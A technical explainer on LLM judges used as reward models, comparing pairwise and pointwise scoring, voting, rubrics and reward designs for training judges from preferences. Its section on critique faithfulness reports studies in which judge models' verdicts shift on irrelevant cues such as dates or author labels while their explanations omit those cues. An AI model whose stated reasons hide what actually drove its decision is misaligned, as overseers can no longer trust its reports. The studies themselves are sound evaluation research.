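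The list judge is slower and less reliable than pointwise scoring. The 16 pointwise calls can run in parallel and generate 500 tokens each, but the list judge has to generate all 8,000 in sequence. It also can't begin until the last response is ready, and one badly formatted output can leave the whole group without rewards. Long responses may not fit in the context window, since 16 agent transcripts of 20,000 tokens each would take up 320,000 tokens.

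Position bias is also harder to control. Two responses have two possible orders, but 16 have about 21 trillion, so the trainer can only shuffle the list and perhaps repeat the call a few times.

Putting more responses in each call doesn't reduce the computation if the judge still scores every combination. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested a judge that scores three responses at a time. A group of 16 responses contains 560 trios, compared with 120 pairs.

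### Comparing without extra calls

Preference embeddings keep all the comparisons but replace judge calls with arithmetic. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced this approach in the General Preference Model. The model processes each response once and outputs a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest case, the vector for response i has two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the strength of the preference for i over j is:

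s(i, j) = bᵢaⱼ − aᵢbⱼ

The logistic function turns this into a probability. If every a equals 1, the formula reduces to bᵢ − bⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If a varies, the model can represent preferences that no single score can, including cycles. For a group of 16, the model runs 16 times, and each of the 120 comparisons then takes two multiplications and a subtraction.

This removes the quadratic number of model runs, but the result isn't a generative reward model. It writes no assessment and can't use more computation on a difficult case. Although it still compares responses mathematically, it summarises each one separately, so it loses the side-by-side reading that makes pairwise judges attractive and can't return to the text to check a point on which two responses disagree.

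A generative judge can instead keep every comparison and write less in each call. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains agents to handle private information appropriately, using a judge that compares every pair of responses in the group. For each pair, the judge writes only a short line of reasoning, a yes-or-no label for whether each response leaks information, and a preference score from −2 to +2. If that comes to 50 tokens, all 120 comparisons in a group of 16 produce 6,000 tokens, fewer than the 8,000 from a pointwise judge that writes 500 per response. The pairwise judge still reads far more tokens, but reading is usually faster than writing.

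Short reasoning may make the judge's verdicts less accurate, although Raychev and colleagues' experiments suggest that this doesn't always produce a worse policy. The effect of shorter reasoning probably depends on whether the judge needs to check facts and calculations or can recognise the better response quickly.

Developers can also do without a separate judge. For *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI had the model rank its own responses by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. This avoids training and hosting another large model, but the model still has to make the comparisons.

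### How NVIDIA's choices have changed

NVIDIA's recent models show that the choice of schedule is unsettled. *Nemotron 3 Nano*, from December 2025, compared responses in a circle. Three months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went back to comparing all pairs for a model built on the same base, to get a high-quality training signal. It used the same group size, 16, and combined the judge's scores in the same way.

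With all pairs, each response's reward averages 15 scores instead of two, which reduces the effect of random errors. The reward also depends much less on whether a response happens to have weak or strong neighbours, because any two responses share 14 opponents. Comparing all pairs was feasible partly because this stage of training was short. At 128 prompts per step and about 30 steps, it takes roughly 461,000 judge calls, while a circle would take about 61,000.

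NVIDIA returned to comparing responses in a circle for the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. It changed the method again in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October, where the judge compares every response with a fixed one from Gemma 4 31B-it, an open Google model. The judge scores responses on several criteria, and training uses the average of those scores instead of one overall score. NVIDIA also trained this judge to reason more briefly and sped up its text generation by having it predict several tokens at a time.

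NVIDIA doesn't explain why it replaced the circle. Both schedules use one call per response, so the change doesn't save calls. It probably makes scores more consistent, because two equally good responses on a circle can get different scores when they are compared with different responses, while a fixed schedule compares both with the same one. Averaging over several criteria should also produce fewer exact ties. The risk is that the policy learns to beat Gemma's answers in particular, or becomes so much better than Gemma that the comparison no longer separates its good responses from its best.

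These models differ in size, training data and much else, so their results don't show which schedule is best. They do suggest that a full round robin isn't the only workable option, even for a company with NVIDIA's computing resources. The latest judge also comes close to pointwise scoring. It still reads two responses, but only one changes from call to call, so in practice it scores each response separately, alongside a fixed example.

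## How does a pointwise judge reach a score, and does its critique explain it?

A pointwise judge has no second response to compare with, so its standard has to come from its prompt and its training. Song and colleagues gave their pointwise judge, IRPM, a long prompt with a detailed scale to make its scores finer and more accurate. By contrast, NVIDIA's latest judge compares every response with a fixed example.

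### The prompt

The prompt tells the model to act as an expert evaluator and to consider six dimensions: whether the response follows instructions, stays relevant, gets its facts right, covers the question fully, reads clearly and avoids harm. It then sets out a scale from 0.0 to 10.0:

| Score | Label | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Excellent | Flawless or nearly flawless on every dimension |
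| 6–8 | Good | Mostly helpful and accurate, with minor issues in one or two dimensions |
| 4–6 | Fair | Some value, but the user would have to edit heavily or ask again |
| 1–4 | Poor | Fails on several dimensions and has little or no value |
| 0–1 | Critical failure | Useless, nonsensical or unsafe |

Harmful content puts a response in the lowest band, however good the rest of it is. According to two short notes, the judge should rely on the response's content and not be influenced by its length. The user's request and the response come next. The judge must write a critique inside one pair of tags and a score inside another, and a program extracts the score.

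A language model writes from left to right, so the score can depend on the critique, but the critique can't depend on a score that doesn't exist yet. Song and colleagues express this as a product of two probabilities:

p(c, s | x, y) = p(c | x, y) × p(s | x, y, c)

Here x is the user's prompt, y the response, c the critique and s the score. The judge first samples a critique of the response, then a score that depends on both.

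The rubric leaves much of the scoring to the model. It doesn't weight the dimensions, so a beautifully written response with one serious factual error could be rated fair or poor. A score of 8.0 falls in two bands. The rubric also doesn't distinguish a 7.0 from a 7.5, although GRPO can turn that half point into a large difference in advantage.

### From response to score

In one published example, a user asks for an efficient and correct C++ function that converts any angle to its equivalent between 0 and 2π. The response divides the angle by 2π, takes the remainder, and adds 2π if the remainder is negative. IRPM's critique covers the six dimensions and describes the method as correct. It lists as minor faults that not every compiler defines the constant the code uses for π and that the function can return negative zero. The score is 7.5, which fits the description of a good response with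 minor issues.

The critique omits a small bug and wrongly describes the result as always below 2π. A C++ "float" holds only about seven significant digits, so adding 2π to a tiny negative angle, such as −0.00000001, gives a number that rounds to 2π itself. The bug probably wouldn't change the band, but a programmer can find the omission by reading the critique and couldn't find it from the 7.5 alone.

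In a second example, the prompt is a student-style question about the wavelength of light with a given frequency. The response first gives the right option, 635 nm, then multiplies the speed of light by the frequency instead of dividing, and ends on the wrong option, 142 nm. IRPM's critique identifies both the wrong formula and the contradiction, and the response scores 2.0.

### Turning a judgment into a number

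The simplest way to get a score from a pointwise judge is to use the one it prints. But before printing it, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and most of that information is lost when only the printed score is kept. Suppose a judge gives response A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and response B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores, which weight each possible score by its probability, are 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B. *TrustJudge* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument.

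Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much it helps to use a judge's expected score (the probability-weighted average) instead of its most likely score. Their judges scored responses from 1 to 9 without written reasoning. On the RewardBench test, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In those ties, the expected score favoured the better response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Since a tie counts as half a correct answer, breaking the ties should add about 3.7 points of accuracy for GPT-4o (0.17 × 0.22) and 6.7 for Llama. The measured gains were 4.0 and 7.1, so nearly all the benefit came from breaking ties.

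A finer scale helps less reliably. When the same researchers extended the scale to 99 points, Llama's ties fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose to 20%, perhaps because it gave the same few scores repeatedly. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Each scale worked best for at least one combination, whereas expected scores beat the most likely score in most runs.

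Expected scores suit a judge like IRPM less well. A score such as 7.5 usually takes several tokens, and the probabilities at the first one cover only the whole number. Writing a critique first also makes the model more certain of the score that follows. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged 10% of the scale without reasoning and 4% with it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which tested judges that reason before a verdict, suggests that the verdict token only records a decision already made in the reasoning. In Song and colleagues' formula, the token probabilities describe the second factor for one critique but leave out the first, the chance that the judge would have written a different critique.

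Sampling several complete judgments covers both kinds of uncertainty. Song and colleagues sample k judgments of the same response from IRPM and average the scores, a method they call voting@k. Liu and colleagues add the scores from DeepSeek-GRM, which ranks responses in the same order as averaging. Adding eight whole-number scores from 1 to 10 gives 73 possible values instead of ten. Liu and colleagues also train a scalar model to recognise faulty critiques and use it to guide the vote.

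Voting reduces random error but not an error that every vote shares. If each vote has an error variance of σ² and the errors of any two votes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the votes' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging eight votes cuts the variance to an eighth of a single vote's. With ρ = 0.5, it cuts the variance only to 56%, and no number of votes can bring it below 50%. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in practice that repeated samples from a judge add little when its errors are correlated.

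### Principles and checklists

IRPM uses the same six dimensions for every task, whether a poem or a physics problem. DeepSeek-GRM reads the prompt and the response, writes criteria for that case, which Liu and colleagues call principles, then writes a critique based on them and gives a score. Scoring 16 responses with eight votes each takes 128 calls if each response is scored separately, but only eight if each call scores the whole group. The judge is then working listwise, however, and the scores may depend on which responses share the call.

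Principles help only if they are good ones. Before training the judge, Liu and colleagues tested self-written principles on two existing models:

| Model and test | No principles | Self-written | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

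Self-written principles clearly helped in only one of the four cases. The filtered set contained only principles that had led to scores agreeing with the known right answer. A judge in use doesn't have that answer, so the last column shows what better principles might achieve. Liu and colleagues then trained the judge to write better principles.

A prompt-specific rubric goes further and breaks the judgment into items that a response passes or fails, so the score is a sum that anyone can check. For the earlier question about why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, a rubric might give five points for explaining the role of starch, three for naming no false cause and two for keeping to one sentence. "Cold makes the starch in the crumb crystallise sooner, which turns it firm" gets all ten points, while "The fridge dries it out" gets two.

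The disadvantage of such sums is that responses can easily tie. These three weights allow only seven different totals, and a response that passes only the starch item gets the same five points as one that passes only the other two. With m equally weighted items, only m + 1 scores are possible.

*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge for generated and edited images. The judge writes a rubric of specific yes-or-no checks for each image, answers them, summarises the answers under three headings and then predicts a score. Because the judge predicts the score instead of adding up the answers, the score can make finer distinctions than the checklist, but a reader can't reconstruct it exactly.

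The judge also looks at the image before writing the checks, so it can include a check for an unforeseen defect, such as a distorted hand. But it may then apply different checks to two images for the same prompt. DeepSeek-GRM's principles may also differ between responses when it scores them one at a time. Developers can avoid this by writing one rubric per prompt and applying it to the whole group.

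Judging all the criteria in one call saves compute but can cause a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the scores on unrelated criteria. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges each criterion separately in its main comparisons. With five criteria and 16 responses, that takes 80 calls, though each can be short.

### Ties and the price of voting

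A pointwise judge can give two responses the same score even when one is better. The 32-billion-parameter version of IRPM did so on 8.2% of test pairs on average. The rate ranged from 5.0% on RewardBench to 11.3% on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. Averaging two votes reduced the overall rate to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%. In a group of 16 responses, which has 120 pairs, a rate of 8.2% would mean about ten ties. The real number may be higher, because responses from one policy are often more alike than the responses in a test pair.

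Voting, which averages several scores for each response, can lower the tie rate even when the judge can't tell the responses apart. Suppose two responses are equally good and the judge gives each a 7 or an 8 with equal probability. Single scores tie half the time, but averages of eight scores tie only 20% of the time, so voting separates many of the pairs by chance. IRPM's accuracy also rose with voting, so some of its new distinctions were real.

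Voting also uses up the saving in calls that makes pointwise judging attractive. Scoring n responses k times takes nk calls, while comparing every pair once takes n(n − 1)/2. The two are equal when:

k = (n − 1)/2

| Responses (n) | Calls with 8 votes each | All pairs, one order | Break-even votes, one order | Break-even votes, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 8 | 64 | 28 | 3.5 | 7 |
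| 16 | 128 | 120 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 64 | 512 | 2,016 | 31.5 | 63 |

For a group of 16 responses, seven votes per response take fewer calls than a round robin, and eight take slightly more. For a group of eight, four votes per response take 32 calls, four more than a round robin. Song and colleagues used this setting in one of their training experiments, and their pairwise baseline also took 32 calls.

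Voting looks better against a pairwise round robin when the two are compared in tokens. Every vote on a response uses the same input, so with prefix caching the judge processes that input once and only generates new output for each vote. With the text lengths from the earlier example, eight votes on 16 responses take 16,500 input tokens and 64,000 output tokens, while a cached round robin takes 136,500 input tokens and 120,000 output tokens. If the pairwise judge writes only as much per call as the pointwise judge, its output falls to 60,000 tokens, and voting no longer uses fewer output tokens.

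Voting loses this advantage against pairwise schedules that need fewer comparisons. Comparing 16 responses in a circle, or each one with an outside anchor, takes 16 calls, so a pointwise judge that votes twice on each response makes twice as many.

### What a critique tells a reader

A critique of one response describes its faults in absolute terms. A developer can check each point against the text, use the critique to revise the response, or search thousands of critiques for a complaint that becomes more common during training. The developer can also see when every response in a group is bad, which a list of winners and losers wouldn't show.

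But the critique doesn't explain why one response scored higher than another. If a second C++ function had received a 7.0, the reader would have to compare two critiques that may not discuss the same things. One might mention the constant for π and the other might not, even though both functions use it.

A comparison of two responses shows which difference decided the verdict, which is usually what someone choosing between them wants to know, but it may reveal little about whether either is good. It also explains only part of a response's reward, because in a round robin of 16 each reward depends on 15 verdicts, each with its own explanation. A pointwise reward comes with one critique if there is no voting, but eight votes produce eight critiques, which may disagree.

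### Does the critique explain the score?

Song and colleagues tested IRPM's critiques in three ways. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter version that printed only a score. It averaged 71.6% accuracy on two tests, compared with 74.0% for the version that wrote critiques. Most of the 2.4-point loss came from JudgeBench, where accuracy fell by 3.6 points. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the drop is about 13 pairs.

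Other evidence on whether writing an explanation helps is mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when they had to answer without one. But in Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, pointwise judges were usually more accurate without an explanation when the researchers used expected scores. Three of the four judges were general-purpose models, but the fourth, Prometheus-2-7B, was trained as an evaluator and showed the same pattern.

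For the second test, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered yes-or-no questions about 1,000 critiques. On average, they judged that 90.3% covered the important points, 95.9% were factually correct and 86.0% were relevant to the score. Finally, GPT-5 predicted the score from the critique alone for 2,000 cases, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with IRPM's scores.

Song and colleagues conclude that the critiques are generally faithful. Their results show that critiques and scores match, so a response whose critique describes a fundamental error is likely to get a low score. But the two would also match if the judge had formed an overall assessment of the response before writing the critique, and that assessment had then shaped both the critique and the score.

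The correlation also covers responses of very different quality, which makes a high value easier to achieve. If the scores in the test had a standard deviation of 2.5, for example, the correlation would fall to about 0.62 among responses whose scores had a standard deviation of 1, assuming the same error in the guesses. In GRPO, the judge has to separate responses to the same prompt, and their scores are often close.

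To test whether the critique affects the score, a researcher would have to change the critique and keep the response the same. If swapping "a fundamental error" for "a minor slip" raised the score, the critique would have influenced it. Song and colleagues didn't do this. The finding in *Cherry-pick Override* makes some influence plausible, since a verdict written after reasoning seems to follow the written reasoning closely. Even if the critique does influence the score, it might leave out whatever led the judge to write it.

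Several studies have looked for such omissions by adding irrelevant information. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges rarely mention the cues that affect their decisions. A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), labelled one of two answers as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet none of its explanations mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its explanations and its choices still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning a cue doesn't remove its effect.

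Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small models pairs of summaries that paraphrased each other, labelled with supposed authors. They report that changing the labels substantially rewrote the explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. The size of this effect is doubtful because their average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 implies, by their own formula, that the embeddings of the two explanations pointed about 120 to 128 degrees apart, which is hard to believe of two texts about the same summaries.

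Their results on changed verdicts are easier to interpret. When the researchers first showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Asking the judges to reason through set criteria barely reduced that share. It fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges had to quote evidence in notes, could not change those notes afterwards, and scored only from them.

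These experiments all used pairwise judges, but pointwise scores can shift for irrelevant reasons too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score single texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random low score from a supposed earlier attempt. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores. GPT-4.1's scores fell by an average of 0.41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.71. The researchers tested two remedies on one combination of model and task, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the earlier score reduced the effect.

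A judge can also reach the right verdict for a poor reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' reasons with reference explanations based on human preferences. On one test, the pairwise judge RRM-32B and the general model Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate, at 74.7% and 74.1%. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the decisive point, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. That 40% rose to 47% when Qwen3-14B was trained only to give correct verdicts, but fell to 29% when the training also rewarded sound reasons. The 8-billion-parameter model showed no rise when trained on verdicts alone, so such training doesn't always make the reasons worse. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and graded the matches, which probably favors judges that reason similarly.

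Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, instead compared models' reasons with people's own, split into separate points. In one case, a user wanted adverts of no more than 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right set of adverts. But o3 gave three of the four human reasons, including the missing product name and the broken length limit, while o3-mini gave none of them and praised the layout and emojis. The best models recovered only about 40% of the human points, partly because they were limited to five reasons per judgment and people had given up to seven.

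Both studies measure whether judges' reasons differ from people's, not whether judges hide their actual reasons. They matter for IRPM because its training rewards scores that put the better response first and never checks whether the critique is right. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a small classifier that read the internal activations of 64 open models agreed with people more often than the judges' verdicts did on deliberately misleading pairs. Some of the relevant information was therefore present in the model but missing from its verdict, though the study doesn't establish whether the judges used it.

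One way to make the score depend on the critique would be to hide the response from the model that assigns the score. One call would write the critique, and a second would assign a score from the critique alone, much as GPT-5 did in Song and colleagues' test. This would require an extra call per response, and the score could miss details that the critique left out. Irrelevant cues in the response could also still influence the critique.

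## How can a pointwise judge be trained from pairwise preferences?

A pointwise judge has to produce a score, but most human feedback only records which of two answers is better. People usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to decide whether one deserves a 6 or a 7. Choosing also reduces the error caused by some raters being stricter than others. A strict rater might give an answer a 5 and a lenient rater might give it an 8, yet both may agree that it beats another answer. Several papers on pointwise judges give reasons like these for training on preferences, including *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and one by Song and colleagues. None of them measured how much cheaper or more reliable preferences are than scores.

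A preference also carries less information than two scores, because it doesn't distinguish a 9 beating an 8 from a 3 beating a 2. If a judge is trained only on preferences, its standard for a 9 therefore has to come from its prompt and its earlier training.

### Learning directly from scores

The simplest method is regression, which trains the judge to predict people's scores and penalises the squared error. A regression model that Song and colleagues trained on the same data as their own judge, IRPM, was about eight points less accurate on two benchmarks. This comparison is hard to interpret because the dataset's labels describe how much better one response is than another, and Song and colleagues don't explain which numbers the regression model learned to predict.

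Another method is to train the judge to imitate the judgments of more powerful models. Song and colleagues give the example of Auto-J, a pointwise judge from 2023. This method needs no human scores, but the judge also learns the mistakes of the models it imitates.

A judge can also copy a larger model's judgments before it is trained on preferences. Jian and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model score pairs of responses, and kept its judgments only if it scored the preferred response more than two points higher. Their 8-billion-parameter judge, PaTaRM, learned from about 17,800 such pairs. Its accuracy on RM-Bench fell from the untrained model's 71.0% to 66.4% after copying, then rose to 78.7% after reinforcement learning on preferences, so the improvement came from the preferences. This doesn't show that copying fails in general, because the copying stage was deliberately light and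 mainly taught the output format.

### From a preference to a probability

A scalar reward model can learn from preferences directly because the Bradley–Terry loss is differentiable with respect to the model's parameters. A generative judge samples its critique and score as text, and the loss can't be differentiated through that sampling. Song and colleagues therefore train IRPM with reinforcement learning. The model generates several judgments, and training rewards those whose scores rank the preferred response higher.

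For each labelled pair, IRPM judges the chosen response G times and the rejected response G times, without knowing which one people preferred.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has one fixed score, but IRPM's score varies from sample to sample. Song and colleagues therefore define the probability that the chosen response wins as an average over the scores the judge might give:

P(chosen beats rejected) = E[σ(sᶜ − sʳ)]

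Here sᶜ and sʳ are independently sampled scores for the chosen and rejected responses, σ is the logistic function, and E denotes the average over possible samples. To estimate this average, the trainer compares every sampled score for one response with every sampled score for the other:

P̂ = (1/G²) Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(sᵢᶜ − sⱼʳ)

With G = 4, the judge writes eight judgments and the trainer makes 16 comparisons. Each comparison is arithmetic on two existing numbers, so judge calls grow with G, not G². IRPM's training went through about 21,000 pairs twice, for roughly 336,000 judgments.

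Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 7, 8, 6 and 7, and the rejected response gets 5, 7, 6 and 4. The average scores differ by 1.5 points, and σ(1.5) is 0.82. Applying σ to the score difference in each of the 16 possible pairs and averaging the results gives a lower estimate, 0.75, because random variation in the scores pulls it towards one half. The judge can therefore raise the estimate by moving the average scores further apart or by scoring each response more consistently.

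### Rewarding each judgment

The probability describes the pair as a whole, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each judgment. Song and colleagues tested five:

- Preference averages the logistic comparisons between one score and all the scores for the other response. In the example, the chosen response's 8 earns 0.89 and its 6 earns 0.60.
- AUC counts the share of the other response's scores that are on the correct side. The name refers to the area under the curve, a standard measure of how often a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one.
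- Mean compares the score with the other response's average. The judgment earns +1 if the score is on the correct side by more than a margin δ, and −1 otherwise.
- Median works the same way but uses the other response's median.
- Interval replaces the average with the less favourable end of a 95% confidence interval around it, so a judgment succeeds only if the separation is clear despite the small sample.

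In the example, the averages are 7 and 5.5. With a margin of 1, the Mean reward requires a chosen score above 6.5 or a rejected score below 6. The AUC reward has no margin.

| Response | Score | AUC reward | AUC advantage | Mean reward | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 7 | 0.75 | 0 | +1 | 0.58 |
| Chosen | 8 | 1 | 1.41 | +1 | 0.58 |
| Chosen | 6 | 0.5 | −1.41 | −1 | −1.73 |
| Chosen | 7 | 0.75 | 0 | +1 | 0.58 |
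| Rejected | 5 | 1 | 0.82 | +1 | 1 |
| Rejected | 7 | 0.25 | −1.63 | −1 | −1 |
| Rejected | 6 | 0.75 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1 | 0.82 | +1 | 1 |

IRPM applies the usual GRPO advantage formula separately to the four judgments of the chosen response and the four judgments of the rejected response, so the judge learns which of its judgments of the same response earned the highest reward. The update applies to the whole text of each judgment, including the critique.

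AUC gives the chosen 8 a higher reward than the two 7s, while Mean gives all three the same reward. Without the margin, all four chosen scores would beat the rejected average of 5.5 and earn +1, so their advantages would be zero and the judge would learn nothing from them.

The Median reward gives the same results as Mean in this example. Interval is much stricter because four scores give a wide confidence interval. No chosen score exceeds the required 8.55, and only one rejected score, the 4, is below the required 4.70. Song and colleagues likewise found that Interval's average reward during training was much lower than that of the other designs, which left the judge little to learn from.

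### Why the most direct reward collapsed

On a 32-billion-parameter model, training with four of the five rewards improved the judge, and Mean worked best by a small margin. The fifth reward, Preference, follows most directly from the Bradley–Terry model, but with it the spread of the judge's scores kept growing until training collapsed.

For example, suppose that late in training the judge scores the chosen response 9, 9, 9 and 10, and the rejected response 3 every time. It already ranks the two correctly by a wide margin. The Preference reward is 0.9975 for each 9 and 0.9991 for the 10, a difference of less than 0.002. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the advantages are −0.58 for each 9 and 1.73 for the 10. The update therefore pushes the judge towards 10 as strongly as if the 9s had been serious mistakes.

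The problem arises partly because the logistic function keeps rising, so a wider gap always earns slightly more reward, even after the order is right. In ordinary Bradley–Terry training, this incentive fades as the gap grows, but GRPO's normalisation restores it to full strength. With the AUC or Mean reward, all four chosen judgments would earn the maximum, so their advantages would be zero and training would not widen the gap further.

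Song and colleagues attribute AUC's greater stability partly to its bounded reward, but that can't be the full explanation because the logistic function is also bounded. The more important difference is probably that AUC reaches its maximum as soon as every chosen score exceeds every rejected score, while the logistic function keeps rising as the gap grows. AUC's scores still had the second-highest variance of the five designs. AUC compares each score with individual scores for the other response, so a single stray 7 for the rejected response encourages the judge to raise chosen scores above 7. Comparing with an average reduces the effect of such outliers.

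Extreme scores would be a problem even if the judge ordered most test pairs correctly. If it gave nearly every decent response a 10, most responses in a GRPO group would tie.

### Polarisation in image judging

Bai and colleagues encountered the same problem when they trained the Thinking Reward Model, their judge for generated and edited images. They first used a reward much like IRPM's Preference reward, averaging this comparison over the scores for the other image:

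σ((s⁺ − s⁻ − m) / τ)

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores for the preferred and less preferred images, m is a margin, and τ controls how steeply the reward rises. Scores for preferred images drifted up and those for the others drifted down, which the paper calls score polarisation. A margin inside the logistic function doesn't prevent this, because it shifts the curve without flattening it.

Their solution, Pairwise Dual-Group Relative Policy Optimization (PD-GRPO), is similar to IRPM's Mean reward. The judge writes eight judgments of each image. A judgment gets a reward of 1 if its score is on the correct side of the other image's average score by more than a margin, and 0 otherwise. The margin is zero for edited images and 0.05 on a normalised scale for generated images, where close pairs are more common.

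Bai and colleagues compare the two rewards' effects on the distribution of scores but not on accuracy. Their results therefore support the claim that a threshold reduces polarisation, but not the claim that it makes the judge more accurate than the logistic reward would.

IRPM and PD-GRPO normalise rewards differently. IRPM calculates advantages separately for the chosen and rejected responses, while PD-GRPO pools all the judgments. In the earlier example with a margin of zero, the only failure is the rejected response's 7. The advantages are:

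| Judgments | Separate groups (IRPM) | Pooled (PD-GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Four successes on the chosen response | 0 | 0.38 |
| Three successes on the rejected response | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| One failure on the rejected response | −1.73 | −2.65 |

Pooling lets the trainer use the four chosen judgments, which have no effect under separate normalisation. But it reinforces all four equally, so the judge doesn't learn which was best and may just become more likely to repeat itself. Pooling can also favour judgments of whichever response is easier to score. Separate normalisation avoids this by comparing only judgments of the same response.

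Neither paper tests the other's normalisation. Pooling alone wouldn't stop polarisation, because pooled normalisation also divides by a standard deviation that shrinks as the judge improves. In the invented example with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 10, pooling Preference rewards would give the 10 an advantage of 2.45, more than separate normalisation does.

### Group size, weak preferences and the margin

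Song and colleagues varied IRPM's training on an 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows each variant's average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The full setup uses G = 4, a sampling temperature of 1.0, only clear preferences, and a margin that depends on how strong each preference is.

| Change from the full setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| G = 2 | 71.6% |
| G = 8 | 73.7% |
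| Temperature 0.3 | 72.1% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 72.5% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 73.1% |
| No strength-based margin | 72.9% |
| Full dataset, including weak preferences | 70.7% |

A small group of judgments often provides no signal because all of them get the same reward. If each judgment has an independent 80% chance of success, this happens 68% of the time with G = 2, 41% with G = 4 and 17% with G = 8. This may explain why two judgments per response were too few. By the same reasoning, eight should do somewhat better than four, but eight did slightly worse and required twice as many judgments. A low temperature has a similar disadvantage because it makes the sampled judgments more alike.

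The training data came from HelpSteer3-Preference, which contains more than 40,000 human comparisons, each labeled with the strength of the preference. Song and colleagues removed very long inputs and pairs with a strength of 0 or 1, where one response was at most slightly better. Training on the remaining pairs, about 21,000, gave an accuracy 2.2 points higher than training on the full dataset, probably because people's weakest preferences are also their least consistent.

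Removing close pairs could weaken the judge in a way these tests don't measure, because it leaves fewer training examples of the small differences the judge will have to detect within a GRPO group. Bai and colleagues instead trained on a mix of easy, medium and hard pairs so that their judge would also learn to detect subtle faults.

IRPM's margin is the preference strength minus 2, so it is 0 when people rated one response "better" and 1 when they rated it "much better". The evidence for this margin is modest. Adding the margin raised scores by 0.4 points on RM-Bench and 1.7 on JudgeBench, where the gain amounts to only about six pairs. Training was also steadier, with smaller swings in the length of the judgments and in how far the judge moved from its starting point.

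### How PaTaRM differs

PaTaRM also compares each score with the other response's average, but its reward depends on the size of the gap. A judgment earns 1.2 if its score is on the correct side by up to two points, 1.4 if the gap is larger, and nothing if the order is wrong. The extra 0.2 matters because rewards are normalised. If all of a response's judgments are correct but only some have a gap above two points, those get positive advantages and the others get negative ones. Once every gap exceeds two points, all the judgments earn the same reward, so there is no incentive to widen the gaps further.

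Jian and colleagues also tested a constant reward of 1.3 for any correct order, but the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy collapsed late in training. They argue that the judge could earn full reward for a tiny gap between scores, so it learned shortcuts and its distinctions became fragile.

This seems to contradict IRPM's results. After normalisation, rewards of 0 and 1.3 give the same advantages as −1 and +1, so PaTaRM's constant reward is nearly the same as IRPM's Mean reward without a margin. Yet IRPM trained successfully without a margin, as did PD-GRPO for edited images. PaTaRM's collapse may therefore have depended on its data, settings or earlier copying stage as well as its reward. The experiments support limiting the reward for wide gaps more strongly than they support requiring any particular minimum gap.

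A judge's scoring scale can still shift when the reward is limited. During PaTaRM's training, the 8-billion-parameter judge's average score on RewardBench fell from 7.8 to 6.7 for chosen responses and from 4.5 to 2.0 for rejected ones. Jian and colleagues point out that this rules out runaway upward drift, but it also shows that the judge became stricter. The preference reward can't prevent this shift, because lowering every score by one point leaves every comparison unchanged.

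PaTaRM starts with fixed criteria for the type of task, such as usefulness for chat, and writes one to three more for each response it judges. In one example, a user asks for an easy way to clean a showerhead. PaTaRM gives a vinegar soak 8.3 based on usefulness, simplicity and safety, and gives a brushing method 4.8 based on those three criteria plus comprehensiveness. Training rewards PaTaRM for ranking the two responses correctly, even though it scored them on different criteria. In a separate test, the choice of criteria made little difference. Peak accuracy was 81.4% with both kinds, 81.2% with only self-written criteria and 80.4% with only fixed ones.

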